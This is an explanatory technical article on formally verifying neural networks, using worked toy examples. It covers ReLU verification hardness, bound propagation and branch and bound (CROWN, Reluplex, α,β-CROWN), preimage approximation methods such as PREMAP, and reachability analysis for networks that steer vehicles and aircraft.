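*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the detector's requirement as a contract that lists assumptions and expected outputs. A contract for the braking car might assume daylight and a clean lens, and require the detector to report 99.9% of obstacles within half a second or else to report "unknown". The contract tells engineers what to test and lets the rest of the car respond when the detector is unsure. Zheng and colleagues stress that it is not a guarantee in itself. Starting from the vehicle still seems better,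 since pixel-level robustness doesn't show which errors lead to a crash.

### Drafting specifications from data and plain language

Even when temporal logic can express a requirement, someone has to write the formula, and few engineers are fluent in the logic. One alternative is specification mining, which learns the specification from examples of good and bad behaviour. Tumova and colleagues cite work that learns either whole STL formulas or only their thresholds. Suppose an algorithm has to find the threshold c in G(d − c ≥ 0) from run A, a good example, and run B, a bad one. Any c above 3 m and up to 6 m fits both. Another example narrows this range only if its smallest distance falls within it, and people are least likely to agree on whether such a run is good or bad.

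Language models can also translate plain sentences into formulas. Tumova and colleagues report growing interest in this, including work from 2025 on guarantees that the translation is correct. Zheng and colleagues say that language models can extract requirements from documents and identify missing assumptions, but they would not trust a model to validate its own drafts. They want engineers to check that each draft has correct syntax and consistent types, that some behaviour can satisfy it, that it traces to a requirement on the system, and that it agrees with observed behaviour.

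A small error shows why the last check is needed. Suppose a model translates "the car must keep 5 m from obstacles" as F(d − 5 ≥ 0), with "eventually" in place of "always". The syntax and types are correct, many runs satisfy the formula, and the formula traces back to a real requirement. But run B now gets a margin of 33, the largest value of d − 5 during the run, although the car ended up 3 m from the obstacle. Anyone who knows that run B is a violation will see the mistake. Agreement with observed behaviour is a weaker test when nobody has judged which runs are violations, because a correct rule will not match the records of a car that often breaks it.

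Experts also write faulty specifications. Property φ2 of ACAS Xu, which turned out to be too strict, requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found genuine counterexamples in 35 networks and proved the property for only one. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

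## How does a verifier prove that a network never fails on a set of inputs?

Katz and colleagues used their verifier to check φ2 on 36 networks and proved it for one. Refuting φ2 for a network required only one input that broke the rule, but proving it required a finite calculation that covered infinitely many inputs. Such proofs are possible because a ReLU network, however complicated, is made up of finitely many linear pieces.

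A ReLU unit computes z, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. In either state its output is a linear function of its inputs, so once the state of every unit is known, the network reduces to one linear function. Finding the largest value of a linear function over a region with flat sides is a linear-programming problem, which computers solve quickly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that verifying a network without any ReLUs is no harder than this.

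The difficulty is that the states change with the input. Here is a network small enough to verify by hand:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network fails if f exceeds 1.2. We call the two units the sum unit and the difference unit. The sum unit's z runs from −1 at the corner (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), and the difference unit's z runs from −1 at (0, 1) to 1 at (1, 0). Each unit can therefore be active or inactive, which gives four combinations, each with its own linear function.

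Each undecided unit doubles the number of combinations, so an ACAS Xu network with all 300 units undecided would have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A unit whose sign is the same for all the inputs adds no combinations. For example, if x₁ stayed above 0.6 and x₂ below 0.4, the difference unit would always be active and only two combinations would remain.

Many combinations never occur, because a few inputs can't set hundreds of units independently. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of linear pieces grows at most like the number of units per layer, raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers averaging 50 units, this limit is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, ignoring constant factors. That is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still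 too many to check one by one.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a failing input is NP-complete. A proposed failing input is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not x" is 1 − x, and "a or b or c" is:

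1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The ReLU makes this 1 whether one, two or all three of the terms are true. The network adds the results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A verifier that can determine whether the network ever produces that total can therefore solve the puzzle.

But a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added units meant to rule out such values, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that these units do not work. If every input is ½, every "not x" is also ½, so the terms of each clause add up to 1½ and the network classifies every puzzle as solvable. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, so the theorem still holds. They compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ for each input and require the result to be zero, which happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

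Making the network simpler does not help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows the same for networks with one input and layers only four units wide, provided they can be deep. Limiting the total number of ReLUs does help, because it also limits the number of combinations. Froese and colleagues show that if 3-SAT takes exponential time, as is widely assumed, going through all the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

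Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof of safety may have to list an enormous number of cases. In complexity theory terms, proving a property for every input is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes.

These theorems concern the worst case, and a network trained to steer an aircraft may be much easier to verify than one built from a logic puzzle. Still, they force anyone who designs a verifier to choose between speed and completeness. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), an incomplete verifier can run in polynomial time, whereas a complete one may need exponential time.

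### Bounds from a single pass

Interval arithmetic is the sound method that needs the least computation. It starts from the range of each input and computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. In the small network, each z lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and f is at most 2. Since this bound is above 1.2, the verifier must return "unknown".

The limit is loose because the two units never reach their maximum of 1 at the same input. The sum unit outputs 1 only at (1, 1) and the difference unit only at (1, 0), and at each of these points the other unit outputs 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it keeps only a range for each unit, not how the unit depends on the inputs.

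Linear relaxation keeps some of the connection. If a unit's z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of its output a against z is a bent line. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed this line in a triangle with three sides:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last side joins the two ends of the bent line. For both units in the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so a is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two limits gives:

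f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. But 1.5 is still above 1.2, so the answer remains "unknown". The triangles contain points that the real units never reach. At the input (1, ½), for example, each unit outputs ½, but the triangles allow ¾ for each.

Ehlers passed the triangles to a linear-programming solver, which becomes slow for large networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that doesn't need a solver. CROWN bounds each undecided unit's graph with one straight line above it and one below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line gives the bound a ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

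To find an upper limit on an output, CROWN starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit raises the output and with its lower line if the unit lowers it. The result is a linear expression in the previous layer's units, and CROWN repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. It then maximizes the expression by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

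The amount of computation grows in proportion to m²n³ for a network with m layers of n units. Zhang and colleagues computed limits for networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for smooth functions such as tanh, because it needs only a line above the curve and a line below it.

Interval arithmetic and CROWN are sound, because the range they compute always contains the true one. Neither is complete, and more time does not help, because repeating the pass gives the same 2 or 1.5.

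### Branch and bound

A verifier can make progress by splitting the problem into cases. In the half of the square where the sum unit is inactive, that unit outputs 0, so f is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which interval arithmetic shows is at most 1. This settles the case whether or not the difference unit is active.

Where the sum unit is active, it outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 exactly, but the triangle around the difference unit still allows f to reach 1.5 at (1, 1). The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the difference unit. Three cases now cover the whole square:

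| Sum unit | Difference unit | f | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Undecided | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 |
| Active | Active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |

So f never exceeds 1, which proves that the network never fails. The margin, 1.2 − f, is at least 0.2 everywhere. No verifier could prove a better limit, because f is exactly 1 at (1, 1).

This method, branch and bound, is complete for ReLU networks if the verifier can solve each final case exactly. After enough splits, no undecided units remain and each case is a linear program. With n undecided units, the verifier may have to solve 2ⁿ cases in the worst case, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most branches early. Here they avoided one case out of four. In a network with 50 undecided units, settling a branch after ten splits avoids up to 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion.

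The order of the splits can greatly affect verification time. One common rule estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the best. A more careful rule computes actual bounds for a few leading candidates before choosing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Beta-CROWN* that the more careful rule cut the average time from 226 to 118 seconds on one set of 100 problems.

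A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the units, for example by cutting the square into quarters. This suits networks with few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits input ranges on small problems and units on larger ReLU networks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

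### Reluplex and other solvers

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, searches for a failing input and proves safety by showing that none exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming that starts from trial values and fixes violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU unit one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

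Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), asking whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to match. That unit's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, and finally sets x to 0.5. It finds this answer without splitting any unit into active and inactive cases. In their experiments, Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times. The method is complete because it can always fall back on splitting.

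Another route is mixed-integer programming, which adds variables that must be whole numbers to a linear program. Each undecided unit gets a switch b, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·b,  a ≤ z − l(1 − b)

Setting b to 1 forces a to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces a to be 0. If b can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe Ehlers' triangle exactly. A general-purpose optimizer usually starts from that relaxation and then branches on the b variables. The method is complete as long as every unit has finite limits l and u. Sälzer and Lange note that this is guaranteed in general only when the inputs have limits too.

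Loose limits weaken the relaxation, which slows the solver. With l = −1,000 and u = 1,000 in place of −1 and 1, the relaxation of the small network would allow f to reach 1,000.5 instead of 1.5. In an early comparison, Katz and colleagues gave several solvers eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. But their encoding for Gurobi used one very large constant in place of l and u, so the result probably understates what mixed-integer programming can do.

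Ehlers combined linear programming with a SAT solver, a program that solves logic puzzles like the one in the hardness proof. The SAT solver assigns states to some units, and the linear program checks whether any input could produce them. If none could, the solver records the contradictory combination and never tries it again. A contradiction between the states of two units can rule out a quarter of all combinations. NeuralSAT, a current verifier from George Mason University, still records contradictions this way.

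Reluplex became known for its results on ACAS Xu. The times below leave out the runs that Katz and colleagues had to abandon.

| Property | Situation and requirement | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| φ2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
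| φ3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| φ4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying away: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| φ5 | Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| φ6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
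| φ9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| φ10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

In about ten days of computing, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. It needed far fewer cases than the worst case allows. The 41 proofs of φ1 took 1.5 million splits in total, and no property required more than 69 nested splits on average, out of 300 units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often tightened the limits enough to settle all the others.

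The size of the input region had a large effect on running time, because a larger region leaves more units undecided. φ3 covers a tiny region and took about 11 minutes per network, whereas φ7 covers every distance up to 60,760 feet and every angle, and Reluplex never finished it. The local-robustness checks show the same effect on a single network. At one input point, Reluplex proved in six seconds that no input change of up to 0.01 alters the advisory, but proving this for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

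### What α,β-CROWN adds

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound. The α and β in its name are two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Suppose that the small network subtracted the difference unit instead of adding it. An upper limit on the output would then be:

(x₁ + x₂)/2 − α(x₁ − x₂)

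With α = 1 the limit is 1.5, but with α = 0 it is 1, which is the true maximum. The original CROWN picks the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU's graph, or 1 if there is a tie. The areas are equal here, so it would pick 1, which gives the looser limit. α,β-CROWN instead calculates how the final limit changes with each slope and adjusts all the slopes together, using the gradient method used to train networks. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time and remain sound.

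The β values bring the splits into the bounds. Suppose that the verifier needs an upper limit on 2x₁ + x₂ in the branch where the sum unit is inactive, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Plain CROWN takes the maximum over the whole square, which is 3 at (1, 1), although that corner lies outside the branch. Wang and colleagues' method adds a term for the split:

2x₁ + x₂ + β(1 − x₁ − x₂)

If β is at least zero, the added term is never negative inside the branch, so an upper bound on the longer expression is also an upper bound on the original. With β = ½, the bound over the square falls to 2.5. With β = 1, the expression becomes x₁ + 1 and the bound is 2, which is the true maximum in the branch.

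The β terms also make the method complete. Some splits contradict one another and leave a branch with no inputs. CROWN alone cannot detect an empty branch, so earlier verifiers that combined it with splitting needed a slow linear-programming check. With the β terms, the limit in an empty branch falls indefinitely as β grows, so the verifier can discard the branch. Wang and colleagues also adjust the limits l and u of the units inside the network, which can give tighter bounds than a linear-programming solver that works with fixed limits.

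The calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many branches in one batch. Wang and colleagues tested their method against an older branch-and-bound verifier, which used a linear-programming solver, on 100 robustness problems for a network that classifies small photographs. The older verifier took 2,368 seconds on average and reached the one-hour limit on 36% of the problems, while theirs took 118 seconds and reached the limit on 3%. Their method examined about 208,000 branches per problem, compared with 1,000 for the older verifier, so the gain came from speed rather than better pruning. It processed roughly 1,760 branches a second, while the older verifier processed about one every two seconds. Part of that difference is due to hardware, since the older verifier ran on ordinary processors.

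Another of their tests shows how much branching adds to the bounds. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved a small network locally robust for 15.8%, and the new method proved it for 72.7%. For another 26.8%, the network misclassified the original image or an attack succeeded, so only 0.5% remained undecided.

Ladner and colleagues report that later versions added cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but that remove some of the false points in the relaxation. In the small network, f never exceeds x₁ on the square. Adding "f ≤ x₁" to the triangles lowers the limit from 1.5 to 1 and proves safety without any splits. Finding such inequalities with a reasonable amount of computation is hard in a network with thousands of units.

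Clip-and-Verify, added in 2025, removes parts of a branch that the bounds have already shown to be safe and uses what remains to tighten the limits on the units. In Kaulen and colleagues' account, its developers report that it more than halved both problem size and running time on one difficult class of problems. They still use mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with CROWN's tight limits in place of a large constant.

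### Training a network so that it is easier to verify

Engineers can also change the network instead of the verifier. Adversarial training, a popular way to make a network more robust, uses an attack to find inputs that fool the network, then trains the network to correct those mistakes. This can produce a network that withstands attacks but is hard to prove robust. Wang and colleagues tested one such digit classifier on 200 images. Attacks failed on 76.5% of the images, but CROWN alone proved robustness for only 1%, and adding branching raised this to 70.5%.

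Certified training makes a network easier to verify. At each training step, the program takes an example, computes limits on the network's outputs for every input within a distance δ of it, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst outputs those limits allow. Ordinary training uses only the output for the example itself. Interval arithmetic is fast enough to compute the limits at every step. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can train networks by passing whole sets of inputs through them on a GPU. Training can also penalize units whose sign is undecided near the examples, which leaves the verifier fewer cases to check.

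The small network shows why this reduces accuracy. Multiplying the output of both units by 0.6 lowers the interval limit on f from 2 to 1.2, so the method that needs the least computation now proves safety in one pass. But if the target output at (1, 0) is 1, the original network gives 1 and the new one gives 0.6. The original network was already safe, and training made it less accurate only because the interval limit was loose.

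Tighter limits reduce that drawback, but they take longer to compute and do not remove the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Suppose that a network with one input should answer "clear" at 0.40 and "obstacle" at 0.60. If δ is 0.15, it must answer "clear" for inputs up to 0.55 and "obstacle" for inputs down to 0.45, so no network can meet both requirements. A larger δ creates more such conflicts. In image classification, networks trained to be provably robust to larger pixel changes typically misclassify more unaltered photographs than ordinary networks do.

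## How can the whole set of failing inputs be computed?

A verifier can stop at the first counterexample. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave full points for any valid counterexample, whether it was an isolated point or one of billions. Katz and colleagues' counterexamples to φ2 don't show whether a network breaks the rule in one corner of the airspace or throughout it. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that engineers can use the whole region to debug the network, add training data from the region, and program the machine to avoid it.

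Mathematicians call such a region a preimage. If X is a set of inputs and Y a set of outputs, the preimage of Y is the set of inputs in X that the network f maps into Y:

f⁻¹(Y) = {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y}

When Y contains the outputs that violate the specification, its preimage is the network's failure region.

### A strip and two triangles

The small network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 1 on the unit square. Suppose that it now fails when f is above 0.5. For each combination of active and inactive units f is linear, so the failure condition becomes a linear inequality:

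| Sum unit | Difference unit | f | Fails when | Failing area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ > 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | Never | 0 |

The states of the units are also linear conditions. For example, "both active" means that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ ≥ x₂. Each of the first three rows therefore describes a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. Together, these polytopes fill the strip where x₁ is above 0.75 and two small triangles to its left, at the top and bottom edges of the square. The strip has an area of 0.25 and each triangle has an area of 0.03125, so the network fails on 31.25% of the square. The counterexample (1, 1) would not have shown the width of the strip or the triangle at the bottom.

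The same reasoning works for any ReLU network, because such a network has finitely many linear pieces. If Y is defined by linear inequalities, the preimage is a finite union of polytopes.

### Listing every piece

One way to find all the pieces is to push the input set through the network as a collection of star sets. A star set consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far one may move along each direction. For the unit square, the centre is (0, 0), the directions are the two axes, and the distances moved along them are x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1.

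The first layer moves the centre to (−1, 0) and changes the directions to (1, 1) and (1, −1), but it leaves the constraints on x₁ and x₂ unchanged. At an undecided ReLU, the algorithm makes two copies of the star. It adds x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 to the copy in which the sum unit is active. It adds the opposite constraint to the other copy and sets the unit's output there to zero. At the last layer, the failure condition adds one more constraint, such as 2x₁ − 1 > 0.5. The algorithm discards any star whose constraints contradict each other. Since x₁ and x₂ still describe the original input, the constraints of each remaining star define a polytope in which every point is a failing input.

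An exact method can also start from the output and work backwards, one layer at a time. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show this on a network with two hidden layers of two units each. The backward pass produces four polytopes at the second hidden layer and 16 at the first.

Neither direction avoids the doubling with each undecided unit. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) reports timings for the backward method on VCAS, a set of nine networks that advise an aircraft on avoiding collisions by changing altitude. Each network has 21 hidden units, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The exact preimage of "clear of conflict" had 131 polytopes on average and took 6,363 seconds (about 1 hour 46 minutes) to compute. Computing preimages exactly is #P-hard, like computing a failure probability.

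### Working from inside and outside

Linear relaxation gives a quicker answer that is less precise. Replacing both undecided units in the example with their lower lines, at a slope of 1, gives f ≥ 2x₁ − 1. Any input with x₁ above 0.75 must therefore fail, which yields the strip as an under-approximation after a single pass. The upper lines give f ≤ x₁ + ½, which is above 0.5 everywhere except on the left edge, so the first over-approximation is useless. Splitting on the units improves both:

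| Splits so far | Area proved to fail | Area that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sum unit | 0.281 | 0.667 |
| Also the difference unit, where the sum unit is active | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| Also the difference unit, where the sum unit is inactive | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

The under-approximation reaches the true area one split earlier. An algorithm that can't see the true area wouldn't know this until the last split.

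Zhang and colleagues automated this process. Their algorithm keeps a list of subregions, each with its own polytope, and repeatedly splits the one whose polytope seems to miss the most volume. It estimates the missing volume by running the network on random points and counting those in the preimage but outside the polytope. It also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to enlarge the polytope, whereas α,β-CROWN adjusts them to tighten a single worst-case bound. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a valid under-approximation. Bad random samples may lead to poor splits, but they can't cause a polytope to include points outside the preimage.

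The algorithm splits input ranges when there are few inputs and ReLU units when there are many. To choose an input, it tries splitting each one and picks the split that gains the most. The first split can gain nothing until its halves are split again. In the example, halving the range of x₂ leaves the proven area at 0.25, but halving each half again makes it exact if the slopes suit each band. Among ReLU units, the algorithm gives priority to one that divides the sample points evenly. The dividing surface is flat for units in the first layer but usually bent for deeper ones, so the algorithm approximates it with a flat one.

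*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to over-approximations and improved the choice of splits. Early polytopes are often empty, so no split appears to help. PREMAP therefore also measures how close the sample points come to satisfying a polytope's constraints. On three control tasks, this cut the number of polytopes in the under-approximations by 44% on average and the time by 51%.

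### From area to a guarantee

A preimage makes it possible to prove something weaker than "the network never fails". Zhang and colleagues define a quantitative property (X, Y, p), which holds if at least a proportion p of X, by volume, maps into Y:

vol(f⁻¹(Y)) / vol(X) ≥ p

Here Y is normally the set of *acceptable* outputs. Proving the property requires an under-approximation of the safe inputs or, equivalently, an over-approximation of the failing ones. After the second split in the example, at most 0.5 of the square can fail, which proves that at least half of it is safe. At least 0.3125 of the square fails, which refutes a claim that 70% is safe.

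In one VCAS test, the intruder was at a lower altitude and descending while the aircraft flew level or climbed, so "clear of conflict" was the right advice. Zhang and colleagues proved that the network gives this advice on at least 90% of the input region by finding, in 5.6 seconds, six polytopes that cover 90.8% of it. Any failures lie in the other 9.2%, though some of that is probably safe too.

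The 90.8% is an exact volume. Random points give only an estimate, which could be slightly too high. The 2023 algorithm therefore computes the exact volume once the estimate passes p, and declares success only if the exact volume passes p too. The procedure printed in *PREMAP* uses only the estimate at this step. Its polytopes are still sound, but a claim about their total volume needs the exact check. With that check, the method is sound, and it is also complete if it splits on ReLU units and has enough time.

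### What the approximations achieved

On the VCAS networks, the 2023 method covered 91% of the preimage with 12 polytopes in 11 seconds, about 560 times faster than the exact method. It also worked on control networks too large for exact enumeration. The hardest control task was Dubins rejoin, in which a network steers an aircraft back into formation. For the widest range of conditions tested, the 2023 method covered 58% of the preimage in 21 minutes, while PREMAP covered 75% in ten minutes.

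Image classifiers were harder. For a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units, PREMAP covered 75% of the correctly classified images when every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took 563 polytopes and six minutes. Without the β terms that carry the effects of a split through the network, coverage was only 16.5%. Small patches whose pixels could take any value were also difficult if they were near the middle of the image. One polytope covered everything for a 3 by 3 patch, but 678 polytopes covered only 43% for a 4 by 4 patch.

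*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends PREMAP to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, whose first layer alone can have 28,800 units. The new version, PREMAP2, picks the units with the loosest relaxation and skips the computationally intensive bounding step on branches that already appear settled based on the samples. On small photographs of traffic signs with a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP.

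Marzari and colleagues gave up soundness for speed. Their method, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network and trains many small decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes that seem to lie entirely in the preimage and tests each with about 1,400 points. If all of them pass, at least 99.5% of the box belongs to the preimage, with 99.9% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for a run of tests without a failure. They compared the methods on one computer:

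| Method | Task | Pieces | Coverage | Wrongly included | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | VCAS | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 |
| PREMAP | VCAS | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 |
| RF-ProVe | VCAS | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| PREMAP | Dubins rejoin | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 |
| RF-ProVe | Dubins rejoin | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

A map with 136 boxes is much easier to use than one with 1,002 polytopes. An error of 0.3% hardly matters for debugging, but it matters more if a machine treats the boxes as safe, because the wrongly included points may be clustered and the machine may spend a long time among them.

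### Enclosing the unsafe inputs

A safety argument needs an outer bound on the failure region more than a list of its contents. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, which computes a set that provably contains every input leading to given outputs. It uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on units inside the network as well. In *PREMAP*'s comparison on a two-input parking task, INVPROP's enclosure was 6% larger than the true region and PREMAP's was 8% larger. On a lunar-lander controller, INVPROP's enclosure was 38% too large after six minutes, while PREMAP's was 25% too large after 50 seconds, mainly because PREMAP chose its splits better.

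Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, shrink the enclosure in repeated passes. They represent the inputs and the computed outputs with the same underlying variables, much as a star set does, so a condition on the output translates directly into one on the input. For the small network with the original failure condition, f above 1.2, the first pass gives f ≤ x₁ + ½, so a failing input must have x₁ above 0.7. On that smaller rectangle the units' ranges are narrower, and a second pass raises that lower limit to 0.98. A third pass shows that f can't exceed 1.02 on what remains, so no failing input exists. The proof needs no splits, whereas branch and bound needed two.

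With the condition f > 0.5, the first pass removes only the left edge, and later passes do no better until the algorithm splits the problem. Koller and colleagues therefore combine the two techniques. They use the enclosure mainly to reach a verdict sooner, but the inputs that remain at any stage also over-approximate the failure region.

### Why volume is a poor measure of risk

The area of three polygons is easy to compute, but with hundreds of inputs, computing an exact volume takes a great deal of computation. The volume can instead be estimated from sampled points, but every split divides the sample. After ten even splits, 10,000 points leave about ten in each part. PREMAP2 draws new points inside each part by repeatedly picking a random direction and moving to a random point along it. With 2,000 points per part, Björklund and colleagues obtained 90% confidence intervals less than one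 percentage point wide on most tasks. These intervals are statistical, so they don't replace the exact check.

Coverage estimated by sampling can reach 100% without proving robustness, because a thin sliver of failures could lie between the sample points. α,β-CROWN could not decide in 267 seconds whether a digit classifier was robust to pixel changes of up to 0.04. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that covered 100% of that input region, "up to sampling error".

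Even an exact volume can be a poor measure of safety when the input has many dimensions. For a digit image with 784 pixels, raising the permitted change from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the input region by (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵². If the network misclassified every image within 0.06 of the original, those failures would fill only about one part in 10⁵² of the larger region, so a classifier could be safe on 99.99% of the volume and still misclassify all the images closest to the original.

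Volume also weights every input equally, however rarely it occurs. The failures in the small example all lie in the right half of the square, where they fill 62.5% of the area. If 99% of real inputs fall in the left half and the rest spread evenly over the right, the network fails 0.6% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it fails 62% of the time, although the failure region and its area of 0.3125 are the same.

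PREMAP2 lets users weight the sample points to reflect such differences. For a patch on a dark photograph, Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to pixels brighter than the rest of the image, but did not exclude them because an attacker might use a lamp or a reflector. However, strong weights leave most sample points with little effect on the estimate. When they used a realistic population model to study a network that predicts high incomes, the effective sample size was only 4% to 7% of the nominal size, and the estimates varied from run to run.

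## How are failure regions verified when a network steers a physical system?

A preimage is the set of inputs for which a network gives a particular bad output. A network that steers an aircraft or a car gives a new output at least once a second, and each output affects the network's next input. In this closed loop, failure is a property of the whole run and can occur even when no single output is wrong.

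Suppose a braking network must satisfy the rule "brake whenever an obstacle is within 40 m". The network slows the car by 4 m/s every second until the gap is 8 m, and then by 8 m/s every second. Every output satisfies the rule, but a car that starts at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m is still moving at 12 m/s when 8 m remain. It needs 9 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

### Following the system forwards

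Forward reachability computes which states a system can reach from a set of starting states within a time limit. The algorithm passes the whole set through the network and the equations of motion for one time step, then repeats this until it reaches the limit. If none of the resulting sets overlaps the unsafe set, no run from those starting states fails within the limit.

Engineers already had tools that did this for physical systems, so some early work converted networks into a form those tools could handle. Tran and Xiang describe Verisig, which turns a network with smooth units into differential equations that an existing tool can analyze together with the vehicle's equations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that this is possible because the sigmoid, a common S-shaped unit, satisfies a simple differential equation.

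Exact reachable sets cannot be computed for most nonlinear systems, so tools compute over-approximations, and the excess from each step carries into the next. Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the centre of its lane and a network steers it so that the offset halves every second. After ten seconds the car is within 1 mm of the centre. A tool that bounds the network separately from the motion starts with an offset between −1 and 1 m and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m. It adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 m, because it does not account for the correction always opposing the offset. After ten one-second steps, its range extends about 58 m to either side.

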